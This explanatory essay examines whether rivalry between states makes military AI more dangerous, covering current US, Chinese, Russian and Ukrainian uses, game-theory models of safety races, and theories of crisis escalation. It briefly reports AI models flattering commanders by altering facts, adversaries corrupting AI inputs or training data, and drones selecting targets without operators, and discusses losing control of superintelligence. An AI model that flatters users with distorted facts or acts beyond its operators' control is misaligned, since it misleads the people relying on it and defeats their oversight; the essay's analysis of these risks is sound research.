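# Does military and intelligence rivalry make advanced AI more dangerous?

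## What the claim says and how rival states now use AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human perception, learning or judgement. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to sort satellite pictures and intercepted messages, propose targets, steer drones, plan supplies and look for weak points in computer networks. Private companies make much of this software, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. States that treat one another as possible enemies now use these systems against each other, and many researchers and officials argue that the rivalry itself makes the technology more dangerous.

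Governments have partly accepted the worry. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents involving very advanced AI. Both governments also want the military advantages, so Lonergan describes a tradeoff rather than a shared wish to stop.

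The argument usually arrives as one piece, but it contains three claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others:

1. Escalation: when a state uses AI against an opponent, a conflict between them becomes more likely to grow.
2. Loss of control: when an opponent is working against an AI system, the system becomes more likely to act against its own operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly correct or stop.
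3. Racing: states that compete over AI shrink their safety margins, meaning the testing, time, human review and restraint that separate normal use from disaster.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, comes close to making all three in a single chapter. She argues that systems could cause accidental escalation if they fail, meet situations they cannot handle or are hacked. She fears that people will start escalation spirals they cannot control, and that competition will push states to deploy systems before testing them enough. Her chapter describes mechanisms but does not count cases, so it is better read as a list of things to look for than as evidence that they happen.

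### The comparison each claim needs

All three claims are about a difference that rivalry makes, so the natural test is to ask how the same system behaves when no rival is acting against it.

Many military AI failures would not pass that test. In June 2026 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). Flattering analysis is a serious problem for a commander at war, but the same model could flatter a manager at an insurance firm in the same way. Rivalry has made the error more harmful for the commander, which matters, but it may not have made the error more common.

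The effect of rivalry on loss of control is fairly easy to test, at least in principle, by running the same drone or software agent on the same task with and without someone jamming, hacking or deceiving it. The effect of racing is harder to isolate. A study would compare how long a developer tests a system when it believes a foreign competitor is close behind and when it does not. But companies also race each other for customers, and if a firm cuts a test short to beat a domestic competitor, that is little evidence about rivalry between states.

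No system can escalate a conflict without an opponent, so counting escalations with and without a rival gives a trivial answer. It is more useful to count earlier events, such as false warnings or recommendations to attack, in an exercise and then against an opponent who reacts. A second comparison is also necessary, between a crisis that leaders handle with AI and the same crisis handled by human staff alone, because states misread each other long before they had this software. If AI makes a bad situation slightly less bad, the first comparison could look alarming even though the second favors AI.

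### Terms

A conflict escalates when its intensity or scope increases in a way that at least one side considers significant. To illustrate the main kinds of escalation, suppose state A moves missile launchers out of their garages as a precaution.

- If the leaders of state B bomb the launchers to force A to back down, knowing that A will see this as a step up, the escalation is deliberate.
- If A meant only to protect the launchers, and B takes the move for preparation to attack and goes on alert, the escalation is inadvertent. A acted on purpose but did not foresee the effect.
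- If the launchers never moved, and B goes on alert because its software misread a satellite picture, the escalation is accidental. Malfunctions and unauthorised acts belong here too.

AI makes it somewhat harder to separate deliberate strikes from accidental ones. A general who orders a strike because of a false reading has acted deliberately, but "accidental" is the better word because the cause is an error.

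Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Among nuclear powers, it rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Garcia argues that AI in nuclear command and control could weaken each side's confidence in that ability. A state that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them first.

In a security dilemma, one state arms for its own safety, a neighbour feels less safe and arms as well, and both may end up worse off. This can happen without a crisis or an aggressor. Secrecy makes the dilemma worse. Garcia points out that states guard their AI capabilities closely, so rivals, unable to judge one another's intentions, assume the worst.

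The remaining distinction is between systems that advise and systems that act. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes options, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Military writers describe the range in between by the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the system may find and track a target, but an operator must order the attack. With a human "on the loop", the system can choose and attack targets while an operator watches and may intervene, and with the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes.

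In practice, these categories overlap. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, summarises work by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They note that a decision-support system has already picked the possible targets by the time an operator "decides". A faster system produces more recommendations and leaves less time to check each one. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. At the extreme, the operator just presses the button and the decision aid works much as an autonomous weapon would, although the law still treats the human as the decision-maker.

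### Four ways rivals' systems meet

The two sides' AI systems interact least visibly through analysis software. Each side's analysts use it to interpret the other's movements, which may have been chosen partly on the advice of the other side's software. Neither side knows how the other's system works. According to Garcia, speed makes this worse because leaders of nuclear-armed states might feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is going on. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group, adds that relying heavily on AI in decisions could leave diplomats less room to stop a crisis that is already escalating.

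Rivals confront each other more directly with partly autonomous weapons, and attack drones show how one side's defenses can lead the other to add autonomy. A pilot flies an ordinary attack drone by radio, which the enemy can jam. Drone makers have responded with onboard computers that can keep a drone on a target the pilot has already chosen, even after the signal drops. Molfar Intelligence Institute expects the next step, in which the computer also finds the target, to need no new technology because the parts are already on sale. Its analysts reason that even a 25% error rate would not deter an attacker, because large numbers of cheap drones would make up for the misses.

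So jamming gives each side a reason to hand decisions to the machine that it would not have without an opponent. This supports part of the loss-of-control claim, but a drone that its pilot can no longer recall meets the full definition only if it then does something the pilot did not want.

States also use AI for hacking and spying. Attackers use it to look for weaknesses in a network, and defenders use it to find those weaknesses first. Spying could lead to escalation because people who discover a break-in to a power company's computers may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage.

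Finally, one side can attack the other's AI itself, using decoys, false data, tampered training material or a direct intrusion. Garcia notes that a system that performs well in controlled tests may behave unpredictably once an adversary manipulates its inputs. This kind of failure is caused deliberately, though the attacker could as easily be a criminal as a state.

### What the four states use in late 2026

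The public record is uneven, and its main sources all have reasons to exaggerate. American officials advertise their systems at conferences, much of what outsiders know about China comes from its state media or from US politicians, and Ukrainians are the main source on Russian weapons.

In the United States the central system is Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence feeds and speeds up targeting. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Because many teams work at once, that rate does not show how carefully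 anyone checked each target. Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

The Pentagon now uses frontier models in these systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Maven users have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract limits. GenAI.mil, a separate portal for unclassified work, already offered Google's Gemini when Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. The portal is still limited. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as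 much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves).

Other American projects remain plans. Congress has yet to fund "AI Arsenal", a proposed set of government-owned data centres for secret work. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a planned tool that would use AI agents to give commanders new target options "within seconds", along with persistent concerns about how to govern such agents.

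The firmest recent claims about China concern cyber training. Two committees of the US House of Representatives found that the PLA uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber exercises, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees cited work on "intelligent attack" in cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practice, and purchasing records in which the PLA sought servers to run such models for a command system. The exercises don't show that the PLA has used the models in real attacks, and the purchasing records are better evidence of intent than of a working system.

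Drone swarms are a similar case. In the state-run *Global Times*, Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026) relayed a claim by the state arms maker CETC that China is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment. State television showed a swarm system called Atlas in March. But Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* that these systems have never been used in combat. Chinese politics may also hold back autonomy. Writers in *PLA Daily* complained in November that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, and the American analysts cited in DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) doubt that the Communist Party will let front-line officers decide for themselves.

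Russia has no frontier model to match the American or Chinese ones, but it can develop narrower systems in its war against Ukraine. Its newer Geran attack drones carry cameras that scan the ground so that they can navigate when Ukraine jams satellite signals, according to a Ukrainian presidential adviser cited by Stanovych (2026) in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*. The adviser said that steering by the Earth's magnetic field is still under study. The hardware is cheap. Molfar Intelligence Institute compares the Kh-101 cruise missile's guidance computer, which weighs about 20 kilograms, with the newer drones' navigation module, which is based on a computer the size of a credit card. Grantland and colleagues also list software that Russian units have for narrower jobs, including Glaz, which takes coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which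 calculates artillery fire.

Whether Russia already uses fully autonomous weapons is less certain. Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article that draws on *New York Times* reporting, describes a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July in which a drone with no link to its operator picked its targets and killed three civilians. Dubow thinks it may be the first such Russian case. In September, however, the Ukrainian news agency УНН judged in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Both accounts could be right if only a few weapons can choose targets without an operator, and those do it badly.

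Ukraine uses Palantir software to merge satellite, drone and other data, and to plan operations. In return, foreign partners train their models on data from the war, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Ukraine and Russia have both fielded drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them, according to McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) that drones make more than 95% of battlefield strikes, but his figure includes drones without AI. His "Army of Robots" is a proposal. McAuliffe finds it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within a few years.

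Of these four states, only Russia and Ukraine are at open war with each other, and of those two only Russia has nuclear weapons. This record includes no crisis in which the AI systems of two nuclear powers faced each other, which is the situation that worries people most.

### The case that AI makes crises safer

The opposing view deserves serious consideration, because armies buy this software for its expected benefits. Mishra and colleagues expect it to improve awareness of the battlefield and reduce misidentified targets and unintended harm to civilians. They describe systems that can pause an attack when sensors detect passers-by or the markings of a humanitarian site. Uncrewed vessels can patrol contested waters without putting sailors at risk.

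The same reasoning can apply in a crisis. A government that can see its rival's troops are on a routine exercise doesn't need to assume they are invading, and if it loses a drone, it has no pilot's death to avenge.

Critics have answers to both points. If fewer of a state's own people would die in a war, its leaders may be more willing to start one, and Garcia lists a lower threshold for war among her concerns. Better information also helps an attacker. Mishra and colleagues' own example is the liberation of the Ukrainian city of Kherson, where accurate data on Russian positions allowed precise long-range strikes. That helped Ukraine in a war already under way, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, being able to locate the other side's forces might calm one state and frighten its rival.

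The disagreement is largely about whether the information stays reliable when a capable opponent is trying to corrupt it. Garcia calls this a paradox because states adopt AI to reduce uncertainty on the battlefield, but an enemy can manipulate the software.

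## Formal models of how a race reduces investment in safety

The claim that states competing over AI shrink their safety margins is hard to test directly because nobody can observe the same state with and without a rival. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets researchers make that comparison on paper. They write down what each side wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Such a model can show whether the claim makes sense and what it depends on, but not how large the effect is in reality, because the researchers pick the numbers.

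### The basic model

Much of the later work builds on a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
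- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds its AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed, one for one.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

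Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team without a rival would gain nothing from speed and so would choose full safety, which means all the danger in their model comes from competition. A real developer might also cut corners to save money or because its managers are impatient.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by d. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the laggard needs the higher score, so it must set its safety level slightly below s − d.

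If the laggard does this, its AI works with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the laggard, which makes s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if

s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without provoking a challenge, which is s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

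The leader must also have no reason to raise its safety level. It has none because the laggard sets its own safety at d/e − d, which exactly ties the leader's score. The leader wins ties, but any extra precaution would make it lose. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives both safety levels as a special case of a broader model, and writes the laggard's in the equivalent form (1 − e) × d/e.

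With a lead of d = 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, the laggard takes no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.25, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The laggard then chooses 0.6, where overtaking and staying behind are worth the same to it (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). The risk is four times higher at maximum enmity, even though the technology and the lead are the same in both cases. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader would take full precautions.

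### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities that teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table gives results from their formulas for μ = 2, meaning that the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice as much as a team loses by taking full precautions.

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
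|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster*

More enmity never reduces the risk, and adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For example, at μ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

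The effect of information surprised even Armstrong and colleagues. Ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. When everyone knows everything, two closely matched teams know that they are closely matched, and both drop their precautions. (If enmity and μ are both low, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only itself.)

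*Racing to the Precipice* suggested in 2013 that near-total ignorance described AI research quite well. That description may fit less well today, because companies publish test scores for each new model. But CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that people agree so little on which statistics matter that selecting them carefully can support almost any story about who is ahead.

### Adding luck and time

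In the basic model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that a higher score raises a state's chance of winning, and they call the strength of this effect "decisiveness". If one of two states scores 0.1 higher than the other, its chance of winning is 50% at a decisiveness of 0, 62% at 5 and 88% at 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety adds more to a side's chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. In one simulation with high enmity, openness was safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. So the warning against too much information applies mainly to the end of a race, when both sides know what they have to build. Earlier on, openness can lead a state that is far behind to stop gambling with safety.

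In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. The false belief in being behind sped up the race, but this is only indirect evidence about safety because it concerns how many missiles were built, not what precautions were taken.

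Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add time. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. In the basic model a narrower gap always makes the leader less careful. Here the effect of the gap depends on the laggard:

- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology isn't much use yet, the laggard waits. The danger then rises if it catches up.
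- If enmity is high and the laggard already has something usable, it gambles at once. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely.

On this account, policies meant to keep a rival behind, such as restrictions on the export of advanced chips, could make a race safer or more dangerous. The effect would depend on how desperate the rival is and how good its second-best technology is.

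The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues study races in which players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, by Domingos and Han, for two companies. It lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice always earns more in that round, but it adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end, including the prize. Players can change course as the risk builds up, which they could not do in a game with only one choice. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks to a race between states could create conditions for cooperation.

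### When safety research makes matters worse

Making a dangerous technology safer can lead people to use it more, or to use a more dangerous version of it. Economists call this risk compensation, and Stafford and colleagues show how it could cancel the benefit of safety research.

In one numerical example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and two evenly matched states can each deploy either a weaker version of a technology, with a 5% chance of disaster per attempt, or the strongest version they can build. If the strongest version carries a 21% risk, there is an equilibrium in which both states deploy the weaker one. If safety research then cuts the risk of the strongest version to 16%, both states switch to it, and the risk per attempt rises from 5% to 16%.

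Once both states are using the strongest version, any further reduction in its risk makes them safer. A single improvement can also be large enough that switching to the strongest version does not increase the danger. Safety research is thus most likely to backfire when states are still holding back from the strongest version and the improvement is modest. This makes the research more likely to help between bitter enemies, who are probably taking the worst risks already, than between mild competitors. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a partial advance, or work on making the less powerful version safer so that states prefer it.

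The example depends on states knowing the risks quite accurately and responding to small changes in them. Governments may be much less sensitive, which would make the backfire smaller. Some newer models leave the issue out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, fixes the rate at which both sides learn to make AI safe, so neither can choose to spend more on safety.

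### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Recent models mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most or all tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it. The main dispute is whether a race to build either is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common view that it is one.

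It's easy to get a prisoner's dilemma by leaving things out of a model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, both states do as little of it as possible. But this definition leaves out the harm from a disaster, so the conclusion is close to being an assumption.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, includes the harm from a disaster in its model. Two states each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c, the harm from a disaster, if either accelerates. Suppose A is 100 and B is 20. If the other state keeps to the normal pace, accelerating might raise a state's chance of coming first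 from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth a quarter of the difference between A and B, or 20.

If c is below 20, accelerating is always better and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 20, a state will show restraint if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it will still accelerate, because it loses c either way and restraint would only give up its chance of coming first. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable, and the states have a coordination problem. In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off and when steady development earns more in the meantime than rushing does. Each state must also be able to detect cheating.

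Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe cost more than a victory is worth, which the 2013 model does not allow. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. Set a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 0. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

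- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If victory is worth only 0.7 more than defeat, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. However, a state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. A state may therefore give up more in a real moratorium than it does in the model.

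Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept supporters' belief that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. That prospect would give a rival reason to attack or sabotage the project before it finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of, and it would only be decisive if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if a democracy won the race and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it could dominate the country and undermine the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

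In one paper's model, restraint is each state's best choice if it expects restraint from the other. The result depends heavily on that expectation. In one of the paper's examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control. They therefore build it, and would hold back only if they put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

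There are two good replies to Katzke and Futerman. One is that a decisive advantage increases both the prize and the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, A − B and c both grow, and it isn't obvious that c grows more. The other is that states may be unable to check on each other. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that reliable verification of an AI treaty is nearly impossible because states can hide or falsify software and training data.

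Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to spot, from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and staff. Both views could be right, since Ferguson is mostly considering drones and freely available models. An agreement would then be workable for as long as superintelligence requires a huge project. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a deal that relies less on trust, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work in return. They find that when the prize is large, this works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

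### Where the assumptions may fail

Most of these models assume a large prize for coming first, which may be their weakest point. In a comparison with the industrial revolution, CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, notes that Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6%. That shift took more than a century, and there was no set point at which one side won. If AI brings power mainly through wide use in an economy and an army, a lead of a few months matters less and rivals are less tempted to cut corners. The models fit much better if a single breakthrough could disarm a rival.

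The race might also continue after someone wins, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and both sides became less careful. Each side benefits less from its own caution when the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

The assumption that safety slows progress is reasonable for long tests and human review, but less so for preventing a drone from hitting its own side's troops, because nobody wants an unreliable weapon. Abraham and colleagues add that rushing might cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the state down. The models therefore apply best to precautions that a state can skip without making the system less useful in the short run.

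Most of the models assume that a disaster would harm everyone, as an accidental nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence would, but many failures mainly harm the careless side. During the Second World War, for example, flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the military moved quickly from biplanes to jets. When Stafford and colleagues assume that the harm falls on the side that causes it, their main results still hold, except that a state no longer has a reason to deploy early to stop its rival from causing a disaster first.

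Treating a state as one player ignores the fact that American companies decide most of their own testing schedules and that politicians have to consider elections. If each company counts as a separate team, merging them into a national project reduces the number of teams, but it might also make the project more military and its rivals more hostile. In the bottom row of the table above, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk only from 45% to 42%.

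### Whether "race" is the right word

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the military analyst Paul Scharre writes that there is no AI arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he pointed out that AI makes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks militaries are competing to adopt the technology well, which depends on their organisational culture. CEPA makes the related point that the leading companies are chasing profits and aren't building weapons.

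This is a fair objection to the picture of two states piling up AI weapons, but it weakens the models less. In the basic model, a team's safety level depends on the gap and on enmity, and military spending isn't a variable. The budget share also leaves out private investment, for which Abraham and colleagues cite a projection of $200 billion a year, and the Pentagon now uses commercial models for classified work. Scharre himself warns that the mere perception of an arms race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

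Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, is mainly concerned with that perception. He argues that talk of a race can help create one by making caution look like surrender and cooperation look naive, and that such talk claims more than the evidence about China's actions supports. American officials have used this language to argue against safety measures. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz presenting light regulation as the way to beat China.

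The models give this argument some support, since their results depend on what leaders believe. A government that becomes convinced that defeat would be intolerable in effect raises e, or the difference between A and B, and that belief may create a prisoner's dilemma. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress could needlessly raise the risk.

The best reply is that the competition is more than talk. Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't prove that the Chinese state is racing, but it gives American officials a real reason to worry.

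## How use against an opponent could cause escalation: the theory

The escalation claim concerns a crisis between two rivals who both have AI in their armed forces. The race models don't cover this stage because they stop once somebody deploys a system. Both sides of the debate rely on reasoning because there is no clear case between nuclear powers to study. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that there are logical arguments for either conclusion and that evidence cannot yet settle the matter. But each argument depends on several steps, some much weaker than others.

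### The fear of being struck first

Several of the chains end with a government that attacks because it expects an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason their way into such a war. Schelling (1980) develops the answer in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which gives each side's results these values:

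- Peace is worth 1 to each side.
- A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim.
- If both attack at once, each gets 0.

Let P be the chance that the other side attacks for no good reason, through madness, mutiny or error. A side that holds back gets 1 if the other does too and −h if it doesn't, which averages (1 − P) − Ph. A side that attacks gets h if it surprises the other and 0 if both attack, which averages (1 − P)h. Holding back is better as long as

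P < 1 − h.

If h is 0.85, each side should hold back unless it sees more than a 15% chance of attack.

Unexpectedly, the model produces no gradual spiral of fear if both governments know P. When P is below the threshold, neither attacks. Each knows this about the other, so the possibility that the other is afraid gives neither any more reason to attack. When P is above the threshold, both attack.

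Schelling gets a spiral by adding a warning system that makes mistakes. The system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid requires less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival notices the added danger and requires less evidence too.

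Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking for no good reason. For every percentage point of danger it sees in the other, it loosens its alarm enough to add half a point to its own risk. Both sides then go from 2% to 3%, 3.5% and 3.75%, and settle at 4%. A stronger reaction makes a large difference (h is again 0.85):

| Points of risk added per point of danger seen | Where both sides settle | Value of holding back | Value of attacking |
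|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.68 |

In the last row, each side does better by attacking on purpose, although neither side's goals have changed. If the reaction reaches a full point, the risk never settles. The numbers only illustrate how a modest change in nervousness could turn a tense peace into a war.

AI could affect this model in three ways. Hurried or automated checking could make fear more likely to produce false alarms, which moves both sides down the table. Better tracking of the enemy's missiles would raise h and so lower the threshold for attack. Better warning would raise the threshold. If both sides' warning systems catch a surprise attack with probability R, the threshold becomes 1 − (1 − R)h, so systems that catch half of all attacks raise it from 15% to about 58%. Schelling even argues that a state can gain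 by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

The most important of these numbers is h. A state with a secure second-strike capability can still destroy its attacker's cities after a surprise attack, so attacking it is worth far less than 0.85 and probably less than zero. At h = 0 the threshold is 100%, and a state gains nothing by attacking deliberately, however nervous it is, although it could still launch by mistake.

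### Less time to decide

AI speeds up threat detection, analysis and strikes, so each side expects the other to move sooner. Leaders then check less, consult fewer people and leave more to software or junior officers, and an error that somebody would have caught gets through. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats this as the most important structural route from AI to instability, and adds that a pause to check can look like weakness. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that hurried commanders may also pick from an algorithm's list of responses and never consider a more inventive way out.

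Horowitz describes how escalation could reach nuclear weapons. A state that fears losing a conventional war quickly might plan to launch its nuclear missiles as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or let officers in the field fire them without a new order.

However, faster software alone doesn't shorten a crisis. A land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so a system that recognises the launch sooner gives a president more time to decide. Leaders lose time only if the enemy's attacks also get faster, or if leaders use the minutes they gain to act earlier. Nuclear planners have also allowed for rapid conventional defeat for decades.

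The argument is therefore stronger for a conventional war, where AI does speed up the enemy's attacks. Such a war can still affect nuclear forces, because the same sensors and command posts may serve both conventional and nuclear weapons. A fast strike on an air-defence headquarters could look to the other side like the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

### Machines reacting to machines

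The stock market offers a well-documented case of fast automated systems responding to one another. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. The two federal market regulators reconstructed the events in a joint report that September:

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of price.
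2. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them on, largely to each other. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, although few real buyers remained.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

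Meanwhile, many share traders had paused their own systems, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Some of this applies to war. The trading programs mostly followed their rules, but together they caused harm that a test of any single program would have missed. Two armies would have more trouble than traders finding such problems, because neither will share its software with the other for a joint test. The selling program also treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. A military system could make a similar mistake if it treated an opponent's reaction to its own moves as new evidence of hostility.

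War is more dangerous than trading in one respect. The exchange could stop everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards, but no authority above two warring states can order a five-second pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

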